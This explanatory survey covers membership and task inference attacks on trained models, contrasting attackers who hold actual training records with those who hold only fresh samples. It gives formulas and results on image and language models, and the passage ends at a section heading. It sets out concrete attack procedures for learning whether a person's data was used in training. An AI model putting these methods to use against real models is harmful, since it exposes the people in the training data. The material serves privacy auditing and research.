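# Strong and Weak Adversaries in Membership and Property Inference: Training Records or Fresh Data from the Same Distribution

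## What the attacker is trying to learn and what data it holds

In an inference attack, someone uses a trained machine-learning model to learn about the data it was trained on. In the most widely studied kind, membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. In related attacks, the attacker tries to learn whether a given person contributed any data, or what share of the records had some attribute. Hospitals, banks and technology companies train models on private data and then let outsiders use them, so what an attacker can learn matters to the people in the data. Auditors run the same attacks to measure how much a model reveals. Success depends heavily on whether the attacker starts with some of the actual training records or only with other records from the same person, group or population.

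A company might train a photo-tagging model on its customers' albums. No single album is large enough to train a good model, so the company trains one shared network on all of them and adds a small personal layer for each customer. An outsider wants to know whether Anna's album was among them. In one version of the attack, the outsider has a photograph from the album, which the network processed many times during training. In the other, the outsider has only a picture taken of Anna last week. The network was not trained on that picture, though it may have been trained on others of her. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) tried both attacks on a model like this in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*. They trained it on photographs of 256 celebrities, 22 for each person, and held out eight more of each person for the second kind of attacker.

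The training set is the collection of records the developer uses to fit the model. A record in it is a member, and any other record is a non-member. An attacker with query access, or black-box access, can send inputs to the model and read the outputs. A white-box attacker can also inspect the model's weights. Some services return a probability for every possible answer to a query, while others return only the answer.

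Most attacks compute a score for each target and label the target a member when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

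Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that averages of this kind hide what matters for privacy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everybody else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone, but only the first exposes anybody. One real attack labels a record a member when the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records with the lowest error, where it should have been most accurate. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. Many later papers do, though often at the more lenient 1%.

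### Four questions about a training set

Membership inference concerns a single record. The other attacks concern either the whole training set or a source, meaning a person, account, publisher or task whose records have their own distribution.

In user inference, the attacker tries to determine whether the developer used any of a given person's data, working from fresh samples, which are records of that person that were not used in training. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the example of a language model that a company has adapted to its users' emails. An attacker could easily have received some emails from one of those users, but has no reason to have the ones in the training set.

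In task inference, the attacker asks the same question about a model that many tasks share. A task may be a person, as with Anna's album, or a separate learning problem, such as spotting posts about the programming language Python.

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as the proportion of women in it. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define this as determining which of two candidate distributions the training data came from. They also point out that, unlike in membership inference, leakage is hard to separate from legitimate learning, because a statistical model is supposed to capture properties of its data.

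### The membership game

Researchers state these attacks as games between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the part of the model's owner. The version in Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, underlies most of the later ones:

1. The challenger draws *n* records independently from a population distribution *D* and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
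3. On heads, the challenger picks a target record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new one from *D*.
4. The attacker receives the target record, access to the model, the number *n* and the distribution *D*, and guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker wins with probability ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR). Yeom and colleagues define the membership advantage as twice that probability minus one, which equals TPR − FPR. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is never wrong.

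Carlini and colleagues change two details. Their attacker can draw samples from the population but does not receive a full description of it, and their challenger ensures that the record drawn on tails is not in the training set. In *SoK*, a survey of such games, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) show that the second change can give the attacker an advantage without consulting the model. Suppose half of the population's probability sits on one very common record. That record is almost certainly in the training set, so a tails draw almost never produces it, while a heads draw produces it about half the time. An attacker who answers "member" whenever it appears gains an advantage near one half. Such repeats are unlikely in varied real data, but the example shows how closely a measured success rate depends on the rules of the game.

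Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, give two reasons to worry about membership inference even when the attacker already has the record. Membership can itself be the secret, as in a medical study whose case group contains only people with a rare condition. It is also the simplest meaningful leak to test for, and a model that fails the test may have worse problems, such as letting outsiders reconstruct whole training records.

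### The task game and its two adversaries

Abascal and colleagues apply the game to sources instead of records. In their setting, the shared network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that the personal layers then use. The attacker sees only the embeddings.

1. The challenger draws a number of tasks from a distribution over tasks, and collects a batch of records from each.
2. The challenger trains the shared network on all the batches together.
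3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenge task is one of the training tasks. On tails, it is a new task from the same distribution over tasks.
4. The challenger gives the attacker a batch of records from the challenge task.
5. The attacker sends the batch through the network and guesses whether the task was in training.

The rules don't specify which records go into the batch at step 4, and this is where the two adversaries differ. If the task was in training, a *strong* adversary receives actual training records, while a *weak* adversary receives only fresh samples of the task. When the coin lands tails, there is no difference between them, because no record of a new task has been in training. If both hold the same number of records and use the same test with the same threshold, they therefore raise false alarms equally often and differ only in how many of the true cases they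 catch. The strong adversary need not know that it is strong, since part of what it wants to find out is whether its batch of Anna's photographs are training records.

If each task contributes a single record, the strong adversary's game reduces to membership inference. If each task contributes several records, the weak adversary also has a signal to exploit, because the model may have learned what those records have in common. Even a simple model of averages produces this effect.

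Kandpal and colleagues had made the same distinction two years earlier under other names. They call the attack *user-level membership inference* when the attacker has a person's exact training samples, and *user inference* when the attacker does not need them. Salem and colleagues use the terms user-level and subject-level games. They classify the subject-level game as property inference because the attacker is telling apart two training mixtures, one with the person's distribution and one without. The attacker is still trying to find out whether a person took part, so the classification matters less than the data the attacker holds.

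### Three roles for the attacker's data

An attacker's data can do three jobs, and papers that describe an attacker as well informed do not always mean the same one.

The first use of the attacker's data is to represent the target. The attacker feeds these records to the model and observes its response. The strong and weak adversaries differ only in which records they use for this.

Reference records are drawn from the general population, and the attacker knows that they are non-members. They show how the target model responds to records it was not trained on. The attacker often also uses such data to train shadow models, which imitate the target model but have training sets the attacker controls. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) measures an attacker's knowledge of the population by the number of reference records the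 attacker holds.

The third use of the attacker's data is to fill in the rest of the training set. An attacker who knows the other training records can work out how the model would have behaved without the target record. The extreme case is the informed adversary assumed in the theory of differential privacy, who knows every training record except the target.

| Attacker | Records of the target | Knowledge of the population | Rest of the training set |
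|---|---|---|---|
| Membership game of Yeom and colleagues | The record itself | The full distribution | Only its size |
| Strong adversary of Abascal and colleagues | Training records, if the task was in | No labelled reference records | Nothing |
| Weak adversary of Abascal and colleagues | Fresh samples | No labelled reference records | Nothing |
| User inference of Kandpal and colleagues | Fresh samples | A reference model that never met the user's data | Nothing |
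| Informed adversary | The candidate record or records | Not needed | Every other record |

The first two jobs are easy to confuse, because authors describe both kinds of data as coming "from the same distribution" as the training data. Kandpal and colleagues' account of user data makes the difference exact by treating the population as a mixture, *D* = α₁*D*₁ + α₂*D*₂ + … + αₙ*D*ₙ, where *D*ᵤ is the distribution of user *u*'s texts and αᵤ is that user's share. To draw from *D*, one picks a user according to the shares and then a text from that user's distribution. A fresh sample of Anna is a draw from her component, while a reference record is a draw from *D* as a whole and, with 256 equally active users, has a 1 in 256 chance of coming from her.

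In the membership game, the attacker must recognise a new draw from *D* as a non-member, whereas in the task game a new draw from the target's component is the weak adversary's only evidence that the source was included. An attacker with access to one kind of draw does not necessarily have access to the other. In the user-level game of *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the attacker can draw on the whole population of records but cannot sample from any particular user's distribution.

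### Why a single record has no weak adversary

In Yeom and colleagues' game, the challenger trains the model before flipping the coin, and the coin decides only which record the attacker will see. Without that record, the attacker has only the model, *n* and the population, none of which depends on the coin, so its advantage is exactly zero. Drawing a substitute at random from the population does not help, because the coin does not affect that draw.

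A substitute can help only if it resembles the missing record more than a random one would, for example because both have the same author or show the same face. But training on other texts by that author or other images of that face could produce the same model response, so the attacker is testing whether the developer used any data from that author or person, rather than that particular record.

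Even an attacker who holds the exact record can end up learning about its source rather than about the record itself. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated whether a record was in the training set from whether a near-copy of it was, which an ordinary test does not distinguish. News articles are suitable for this because many outlets print the same agency text with small changes. Liu and colleagues took 200 articles with near-copies and 100 without from the CC-News collection and fine-tuned a language model 128 times on varying selections. They set the attack's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, on the usual assumption that no near-copy is present. When the training set contained a near-copy of an article but not the article itself, the attack labelled the article a member 99.7% of the time. For articles without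 near-copies, the false positive rate stayed close to 1%.

The harm depends on how common near-copies are. If one absent article in ten has a near-copy in the training set, the overall FPR is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11% where the auditor expected 1%. The attacker could easily tell whether the family was present, with an AUC of 0.98. In effect, the attacker with an absent article was a weak adversary whose source was the family of near-copies, and it passed the threshold about as often as an attacker with a true member. The exact wording also left its own trace in language models. On a second collection, drawn from Wikipedia, an attacker who knew that the family was present and calibrated for it could still tell whether the exact passage was there, with an advantage of about 0.99. That attacker needed knowledge of the rest of the training set, which is the third job rather than the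 first.

Several attacks assume something between having the record and lacking it, and each also changes what the attacker is trying to learn. *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025) considers an attacker with only part of a record, and describes an earlier attack that tests whether any training point fell within a given range. Some researchers have proposed counting a text as a member if a close paraphrase was in the training set. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, found that membership tests remain unreliable under this looser definition, because someone who plants suitable texts in the training data can make them perform worse than chance. In Zhu and Yang's *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), the attacker has no samples, only a few clues about a person. The attacker questions a language model and judges from its replies whether the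 training data contained information about that person, with an AUC of up to 0.97. This question is broader than user inference, because information about a person may come from records that other people wrote.

### Other attackers that the literature calls strong

"Strong" has at least four other established uses in this field:

- **Knowing half the members.** Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, test a defence against a "strong adversary" who knows half of the training records and an equal number of non-members.
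- **Knowing all records but one.** In the strong-adversary experiment that Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, describe and call often unrealistic, the attacker has the rest of the training set and must say which of two candidates completed it.
- **Telling a member from its close neighbours.** For Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, "strong membership inference" means distinguishing a training record from one that differs from it only slightly, and the existing attacks they tried could not do it.
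- **Training many shadow models.** Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, call an attack strong when it calibrates its score on many such models, 128 in most of their experiments, and weak when it trains none.

The first two uses concern the rest of the training set, the third concerns how difficult the question is, and the fourth concerns computing power. None of them determines whether the attacker holds the target's training records or fresh samples. An attacker with last week's picture of Anna and enough computing power to train 128 shadow models would be strong by Hayes and colleagues' standard but weak by Abascal and colleagues' standard.

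## Why fresh samples carry a signal, in a model of averages

A fresh picture of Anna helps an attacker only if training leaves a trace of Anna herself, not just of the pictures in the training set. Abascal and colleagues calculate the size of this trace in a case simple enough to solve by hand, where the owner publishes an average instead of a neural network. Like a shared network, the average pools many small batches of data, none sufficient alone, to estimate something they have in common.

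### The model and the attack

Every record is a list of *d* numbers, and the data have three levels:

- The population has a common mean *c*.
- Each of *T* tasks has its own mean, which scatters around *c* with variance *s*² in every coordinate.
- Each task supplies *N* records, which scatter around the task's mean with variance *v*² in every coordinate.

All the scatter is normally distributed and independent across coordinates. If the tasks are people and the records are photographs, *s*² measures how much people differ from one another, and *v*² measures how much photographs of the same person differ. The owner publishes *a*, the average of all *TN* records.

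The attacker holds *k* records of one task, with *k* no larger than *N*, and wants to know whether that task's data went into the average. If it did, the strong adversary's records are a random selection from the *N* training records, while the weak adversary's are new draws around the same task mean. Either attacker averages its own records to get *b* and computes the score

*z* = ⟨*a* − *c*, *b* − *c*⟩.

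The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The score is high when the published average deviates from the common mean in the same directions as the attacker's records do.

The score comes from an attack on single records in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015). The attack was motivated by genetic studies that publish the frequency of each of many variants among patients with some disease. Someone who has a person's genome can correlate it with the published frequencies to tell whether that person was one of the patients. In the paper's version of the score, a single reference record replaces *c*.

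### Where the signal comes from

The deviation of the published average is itself an average over tasks:

*a* − *c* = (1/*T*) × the sum, over all tasks, of (the task's training average − *c*).

If the target task is absent, no term in this sum depends on the attacker's records. Positive and negative products are equally likely and cancel on average, so the expected score is 0 for both adversaries.

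If the target task is present, one term in the sum concerns the same task as *b*, and the other terms still contribute nothing on average. The expected score is therefore 1/*T* times the expected inner product of two deviations from *c*, one for the task's training average and one for the attacker's batch. Each deviation combines the displacement of the task's mean from *c* with the scatter of the available records around that mean.

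The displacement is the same for both adversaries. Its expected squared length is *ds*², because each of the *d* coordinates contributes *s*², so each adversary's expected score is (*d*/*T*)*s*².

The scatter helps only the strong adversary. A weak adversary's records scatter independently of the training records, so the products again cancel. A strong adversary's records are in both averages, with weight 1/*N* in the training average and 1/*k* in the batch. Each record's product with itself contributes *dv*²/(*Nk*) on average, and *k* of them contribute *dv*²/*N*. The expected scores are therefore:

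- **Task absent, either adversary:** 0
- **Task present, weak adversary:** (*d*/*T*) · *s*²
- **Task present, strong adversary:** (*d*/*T*) · (*s*² + *v*²/*N*)

One can think of the *s*² term as information the average retains about the distribution, and of the *v*²/*N* term as information it retains about the particular records. A strong adversary benefits from both terms, and a weak adversary only from the *s*² term. The *s*² term remains even at *N* = 1, so a different picture of Anna can carry a signal even if the owner used only one picture of her.

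When *s*² = 0, all the records come from one population, so tasks no longer matter. The owner averages *n* = *TN* records, and the strong adversary's expected score becomes *dv*²/*n*. This agrees with Gaucher and colleagues' analysis of ordinary membership inference, where members score about *d*/*n* when each coordinate has variance 1, and non-members score 0 on average.

### How much noise surrounds the signal

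Whether an attacker can detect a difference in expected scores depends on how much the scores fluctuate. For an absent task, *a* − *c* and *b* − *c* are independent. Each coordinate of *a* − *c* has variance (1/*T*)(*s*² + *v*²/*N*), and each coordinate of *b* − *c* has variance *s*² + *v*²/*k*. The variance of a product of independent variables with mean zero is the product of their variances, and there are *d* such products to add up:

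Var(*z*) = (*d*/*T*)(*s*² + *v*²/*N*)(*s*² + *v*²/*k*).

The attacker's batch size *k* appears here but not in the expected scores. Holding more records steadies the score without raising it.

The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the expected score for a present task divided by the standard deviation of scores for absent tasks, is a useful measure of the attack's strength. Abascal and colleagues simulated the attack with *T* = *d* = 256, *N* = 8 and *k* = 4. The formulas give the values below for these sizes, with *v*² = 1 and three choices of *s*². The AUC and TPR values are calculated as if the scores were normally distributed, which is a close approximation with 256 coordinates.

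| | *s*² = 1 | *s*² = 0.1 | *s*² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score, strong adversary | 1.125 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Expected score, weak adversary | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, absent tasks | 1.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| AUC, strong adversary | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| AUC, weak adversary | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, strong adversary | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| TPR at 1% FPR, weak adversary | 7% | 2% | 1% |

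When people differ from one another as much as one person's pictures do, fresh pictures are nearly as useful to the adversary as training pictures. Abascal and colleagues describe the gap in this model as "observable, but not too large", which fits the column for *s*² = 1. At *s*² = 0.1 the weak adversary gets less than half of the strong adversary's signal, and at *s*² = 0 it can only guess.

The strong adversary's AUC changes much less across the table. Its expected score falls by a factor of nine, but most of the noise also came from differences between tasks and disappears with them. In this model, similarity between people protects them well against an attacker with fresh samples but poorly against one with training records.

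It is also hard to tell whether the owner used a particular record or only others from the same source. Suppose that *s*² = *v*² = 1 and the attacker has one picture of Anna. The expected score is 1.125 if the owner used that picture, and 1.0 if the owner used eight other pictures of her instead. The standard deviation is about 1.5, twelve times the difference. The score therefore gives fair evidence that Anna took part, but almost none about which of her pictures the owner used. Abascal and colleagues make the related point that tracing a task is easier than tracing an individual record.

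### What widens and closes the gap

The weak adversary's expected score is *s*²/(*s*² + *v*²/*N*) times the strong adversary's. This ratio is one half when *N* = *v*²/*s*², and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. For *s*² = 0.1 and *v*² = 1, it rises from 44% with 8 records per task to 93% with 128. The average of a large batch of Anna's pictures is close to her true mean, so publishing it reveals little about the individual pictures beyond that mean.

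For a strong adversary who holds all *N* training records, the two bracketed factors in the variance are equal, so the signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to √(*d*/*T*), which does not depend on *N*, *s*² or *v*². Larger batches therefore close the gap between the two adversaries by raising the weak adversary's ratio, and they do not make the average safer for Anna.

Increasing the number of tasks, *T*, by contrast, reduces both adversaries' signal-to-noise ratios by the same factor. Both expected scores are proportional to 1/*T* and both signal-to-noise ratios to 1/√*T*, so halving the signal-to-noise ratios takes four times as many tasks. The adversaries' AUCs move closer together because both approach 0.5. This is consistent with Abascal and colleagues' experiments on small networks with synthetic data, where more records per task or more tasks narrowed the gap in AUC.

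An owner could also add random noise to the average before publishing it. Independent noise leaves the expected scores unchanged but increases their variance, so it weakens both adversaries in the same proportion. Halving their signal-to-noise ratios takes enough noise to double the standard deviation of the published average around *c*, so modest noise gives little protection. For single records, Gaucher and colleagues prove more generally that members score about *d*/*n* on average however the owner computes the estimate, provided that the estimate is accurate enough and the owner does not already know the true mean.

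These scores are all averages over tasks, and an unusual person is easier to detect. If Anna's mean lies twice as far from *c* as Bob's, a weak adversary's expected score for her is four times as high, while with a large batch the noise only doubles. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) establishes the same pattern for single records in an average. How much a record leaks depends on its distance from the population mean, measured relative to the population's spread and divided by the number of records.

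### Whether the strong adversary always wins

Abascal and colleagues conclude from their theorems that the strong adversary always has the higher success rate. As in the task game generally, both adversaries have the same FPR if they use equal batch sizes and the same threshold. The strong adversary has the higher expected score for present tasks. They also prove that the variance for a present task is at most three times the variance for an absent one.

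These facts do not imply the conclusion. When *s*² = *v*² = 1, the expected scores are 1.125 for the strong adversary and 1.0 for the weak one. At a threshold that gives an FPR of 1%, the strong adversary would detect 8% of the present tasks if its scores had the same variance as those of absent tasks. The weak adversary would detect about 20% if its scores had three times that variance, which the bound allows, because a wider distribution puts more scores above a high threshold. The simulation makes such a reversal implausible for the sizes it covers, but it cannot prove that the strong adversary always does better.

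The bound is loose because its proof relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and then drops a term for the correlation between *a* and *b*. That correlation is enough to settle the question, by a short argument that is not in the paper. Take one coordinate, rescale the deviations of *a* and *b* so that each has variance 1, and call the results *x* and *y*. Let ρ be their correlation. Then

*xy* = ¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)².

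The sum *x* + *y* has variance 2(1 + ρ), the difference *x* − *y* has variance 2(1 − ρ), and for normal variables with equal variances the two are independent. The product *xy* therefore has the same distribution as

½(1 + ρ)*G* − ½(1 − ρ)*H*,

where *G* and *H* are the squares of two independent standard normal variables. Neither square is ever negative, so a larger ρ makes this expression larger whatever values they take. The same holds for the sum over coordinates, and the attacker with the higher correlation exceeds every threshold more often.

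For a present task, the correlations are

- **Weak adversary:** ρ = *s*² / √(*T*(*s*² + *v*²/*N*)(*s*² + *v*²/*k*))
- **Strong adversary:** ρ = (*s*² + *v*²/*N*) / √(*T*(*s*² + *v*²/*N*)(*s*² + *v*²/*k*))

The strong adversary's is higher whenever *v*² is above zero, so Abascal and colleagues' claim is correct for this model, this score and equal batch sizes. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, they claimed a "strict separation" between the adversaries, which is justified within the model. In the 2026 conference version, they present the analysis only as motivation for their attacks.

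By the same argument, the variance for a present task is exactly (1 + ρ²) times the variance for an absent one. Since ρ² is at most 1/*T*, the increase with 256 tasks is at most 0.4%, far less than a factor of three.

A better test would not change the comparison much. Azize and Basu show that for an average of single records with equal variances in every coordinate, the inner-product test is asymptotically as powerful as the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test possible. In the task model, the likelihood ratio combines the same inner product with a correction for the lengths of the two vectors. With 256 tasks, the correction fluctuates at most one-sixteenth as much as the inner product.

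### Whether more fresh samples can make up the difference

An attacker who lacks the training records may still have many more fresh ones. Azize and Basu's analysis of an attacker with the wrong target helps show how much signal these carry. Their attacker tests for a record similar, but not identical, to the one that may be in the average. The signal is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two records, both measured from the population mean.

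Two pictures of the same person are similar in this sense. If the owner used one picture per person and *s*² = *v*², the angle between a fresh picture and the training picture is about 60 degrees (a cosine of one half) when *d* is large. With *T* = *d*, an attacker with the training picture has a membership advantage of 0.38 by Azize and Basu's formula, compared with 0.20 for an attacker with the fresh picture.

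When each task has several records, the training average replaces the true target, and the attacker's batch average replaces the similar one. Adding fresh samples brings the batch average closer to the task's true mean. But the published average contains the mean of the *N* records the owner used, which differs from the true mean by chance, and the attacker can't learn that difference from any number of fresh samples.

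The size of the remaining gap is not stated in the paper but follows from its formulas. As *k* grows without limit, the weak adversary's signal-to-noise ratio approaches

√(*d*/*T*) · √(*s*²/(*s*² + *v*²/*N*)).

A strong adversary with all *N* training records has √(*d*/*T*). Even with unlimited fresh samples, the weak adversary therefore reaches only √(*s*²/(*s*² + *v*²/*N*)) times this value. With *N* = 8 and *v*² = 1, this factor is 0.94 for *s*² = 1 and 0.67 for *s*² = 0.1.

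The weak adversary can still beat a strong one who holds only a few of the training records. The signal-to-noise ratio equals √*d* · ρ, so for a given *d* we can also use ρ to rank attackers with different batch sizes. With *N* = 8 and *s*² = *v*² = 1, two fresh records give a higher ratio than one training record. It takes 6 fresh records to match two training records and 19 to match three, and no number matches four. Fresh records help much less when *s*² = 0.1. It then takes 9 to match one training record and 54 to match two, and no number matches three.

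Abascal and colleagues' claim of "always" therefore depends on both adversaries having the same number of records. In practice, the numbers may differ. Someone who follows Anna's public account could collect hundreds of new pictures, while someone with a leaked fragment of the training set might have only one.

### What the attacker already knows

Both adversaries in this analysis know the common mean *c* exactly. They need it to compute the score, because measuring deviations from the wrong point gives absent tasks a positive score on average and adds noise. To choose a threshold for a given FPR, they also need to know how much the scores of absent tasks vary, which depends on *s*², *v*², *T* and *N*.

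Gaucher and colleagues make a similar assumption for single records and acknowledge that it makes the attack less realistic. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* covers an attacker who has only samples from the population and must estimate what the two adversaries here know from the start.

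## The gap measured on shared image and text models

In the model of averages, a fresh picture of Anna is almost as useful to an attacker as a training picture when people differ enough from one another. Neural networks can also memorise individual records, which gives the strong adversary more information to use. Abascal and colleagues compared the two adversaries in five experiments on trained networks. The strong adversary did clearly better in four, and the two performed almost equally in the fifth.

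### Training a shared network

Each task has its own output layer, which turns the shared network's embedding into a prediction by taking weighted sums of its numbers. A round of training has four steps:

1. The developer passes each task's records through the shared network and then through that task's output layer.
2. The developer computes the loss, a measure of prediction error, for each task and averages it over the tasks.
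3. The training algorithm adjusts each output layer to reduce the loss on its own task.
4. The algorithm adjusts the shared network to reduce the average loss.

Anna's photographs therefore affect her own output layer and the shared network, but they affect Bob's output layer only indirectly. In some designs for privacy-preserving collaborative learning, only the shared network is released and the participants keep their output layers.

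An output layer trained on 22 photographs overfits easily, so Abascal and colleagues cut the embeddings down to 16 or 32 numbers, penalised large weights, limited the size of each update and randomly cropped and flipped the images. They also trained the output layers alone for a while before training everything together. Even so, 200 to 300 passes over so few records left plenty of room for memorisation.

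### Two attacks without shadow models

Earlier attacks on image networks relied on the network giving similar embeddings to a training image and its rotated or flipped copies. Abascal and colleagues treat several photographs of one person like such copies. If the network trained on that person, the embeddings of the photographs should be related in a way that those of a person outside the training data are not. The attacker looks for this relation within a single batch and needs no shadow model for comparison.

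The *coordinate-wise variance* attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends a batch of the target's records to the network and collects the embeddings.
2. The attacker computes the variance of each coordinate across the batch.
3. The attacker averages these variances and compares the result with a threshold.

On the image networks, the embeddings of people in the training set had higher variance than those of people outside it, although one might expect training to pull each person's photographs together. Abascal and colleagues trace this to the output layers, which resembled one another and made the network "overconfident" in certain directions, stretching the embeddings along them. On the text model with users as tasks, the output layers were nearly perpendicular to one another, and users in the training set had lower variance than other users. An attacker has to know whether to expect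 higher or lower variance for members, and cannot learn this from the target's batch alone.

The *pairwise inner product* attack has a more consistent direction, with higher scores for trained tasks in every experiment:

1. The attacker collects the embeddings, subtracts the average embedding and applies a whitening transformation.
2. For every pair of records in the batch, the attacker takes the absolute value of the inner product of their embeddings. On text models, dividing by the lengths of the two embeddings first works better.
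3. The attacker averages over the pairs and compares the result with a threshold.

Whitening rescales the embedding space so that all directions have equal variance and no two coordinates are correlated. Without it, a few directions in which everybody's embeddings vary widely can dominate the inner products. To estimate those directions, the attacker needs embeddings from other tasks too. Abascal and colleagues pooled the embeddings of every task in the experiment except the target, which on the celebrity photographs meant 511 other people. The attacker needs these people's photographs as reference data, but doesn't need labels showing which of them were in training.

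### People as tasks

Three of the five experiments treat each person as a task. The table gives the AUCs for all five, with the strong adversary's figure first in each pair.

| Tasks | Training records per task | Records per attempt | AUC, variance | AUC, inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA people | 22 | 8 / 4 | 0.917 / 0.552 | 0.878 / 0.533 |
| FEMNIST writers | 128 | 16 / 8 | 0.691 / 0.574 | 0.657 / 0.544 |
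| Stack Overflow users | at least 32 | 8 / 4 | 1.000 / 0.556 | 0.999 / 0.624 |
| CelebA attributes | at least 1,024 | 16 / 8 | 0.745 / 0.567 | 0.757 / 0.543 |
| Stack Overflow topics | 1,024 | 32 / 16 | 0.918 / 0.909 | 0.943 / 0.935 |

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 facial attributes, such as blond hair. Abascal and colleagues took ResNet34, an image network already trained on general photographs, and trained it further to recognise attributes, with one output layer per celebrity. They then attacked the 256 people in the training set and 256 others, 128 times each, using a new random selection of photographs each time. At an FPR of 1%, the strong adversary identified 61.2% of the people in the training set with the variance attack, while the weak adversary identified 2.9%.

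The weak adversary's 2.9% is better than guessing, but it is based on very few people, and redrawing the photographs 128 times does not add more. Always misjudging two or three people absent from training would be enough for an FPR of 1%, and 2.9% of the people in the training data is about seven.

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the gap was even wider. The shared network was BERT Small, a language model with 29 million parameters, and each user had an output layer that predicted which of 256 topics a post was about. Half of the 256 users were in the training set. At an FPR of 1%, the inner product attack identified 98.5% of the users in the training set from their training posts and 8.2% from fresh posts. Abascal and colleagues suggest that users are easy to tell apart because they keep to a few subjects. The median user had posted on 31 of the 256 topics.

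FEMNIST contains handwritten characters sorted by writer. Abascal and colleagues trained a small ResNet on 128 writers with 128 images each. At an FPR of 1%, even the strong adversary found only 3% of the trained writers, and the paper gives no figure for the weak adversary at that rate. When the inner product attack labelled the highest-scoring tenth of writers as members, the strong adversary had a TPR of 14.3% and an FPR of 5.7%, compared with 11.2% and 8.8% for the weak one. Abascal and colleagues write that the weak adversary's TPR was 2.5 times its FPR at this threshold, but by these figures the ratio was 2.5 for the strong adversary and 1.3 for the weak one.

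The gap is smaller on FEMNIST than on CelebA almost entirely because the strong adversary did worse on FEMNIST; the weak adversary's AUC was about the same on both. Having more records per person may have reduced how much the FEMNIST network memorised each one, though the two experiments also used different networks and very different images.

The 2026 conference version adds a model that generates text. According to a third-party summary of that version, Abascal and colleagues adapted Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google, to Reddit users, treating each user as a task. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The AUC was 0.844 for the strong adversary and 0.766 for the weak one. At an FPR of 1%, the strong adversary identified 19.7% of the trained users and the weak one identified 19.0%, so fresh posts were nearly as useful as training posts for identifying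 the easiest targets.

### Topics and attributes as tasks

In the remaining two experiments, each task is a classification problem. On Stack Overflow, Abascal and colleagues trained a somewhat larger BERT model on 70 topics and held out another 70. For example, if Python was a training topic, one output layer learned to detect whether a post was about Python; otherwise, no output layer learned from posts with that label. On CelebA, they trained a larger ResNet to detect 20 of the facial attributes, held out the other 20, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

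When the tasks were topics, fresh posts worked almost as well as training posts. Abascal and colleagues attribute this to the labels. A network that tags everybody's photographs for the same attributes can do so without distinguishing one person from another, so any trace of a particular person is a by-product of training. A network that detects posts about Python has to give them distinctive embeddings, and it is useful only if it does the same for new posts, so the weak adversary's fresh posts show the pattern too. The Reddit result may have a similar explanation, because a text generator learns to predict each user's own words, which serve as both data and labels.

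This cannot be the whole explanation, because the CelebA attributes define their labels in the same way and the gap there stayed wide, with an AUC of about 0.75 for the strong adversary and about 0.55 for the weak one. In the model of averages, topics may differ more from one another than attributes do. For example, posts about Python share a vocabulary, while people who wear glasses may have little else in common.

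The two Stack Overflow experiments differ in the number of posts per task as well as in their labels. Each topic had 1,024 training posts, while some users had only 32, and in the model of averages, increasing the number of records per task is enough to close the gap. A post can also belong to several topics, so a post about an absent topic may have been in training under another one. Recognising a training post is then weaker evidence of whether the topic was included, which reduces the strong adversary's advantage.

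One pair of published figures makes the strong and weak adversaries look even closer on topics than they are. An attacker with no labelled data cannot set a threshold for a chosen FPR, so Abascal and colleagues also tried labelling a fixed share of tasks as members. With the top tenth labelled, the strong adversary reached a TPR of 19.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, and the weak one 19.6% at 0.2%. But half of the topics were in training, so labelling a tenth of all topics can find at most 20% of the trained ones, and both adversaries were close to that limit. On Stack Overflow users, labelling the top tenth gave TPRs of 19.9% and 16.3%, although the adversaries were far apart at an FPR of 1%. Labelling the top half is a better comparison, and the gap on topics is still small, with 87.0% of the strong adversary's labels correct and 85.9% of the weak adversary's.

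### Twice as many records for the strong adversary

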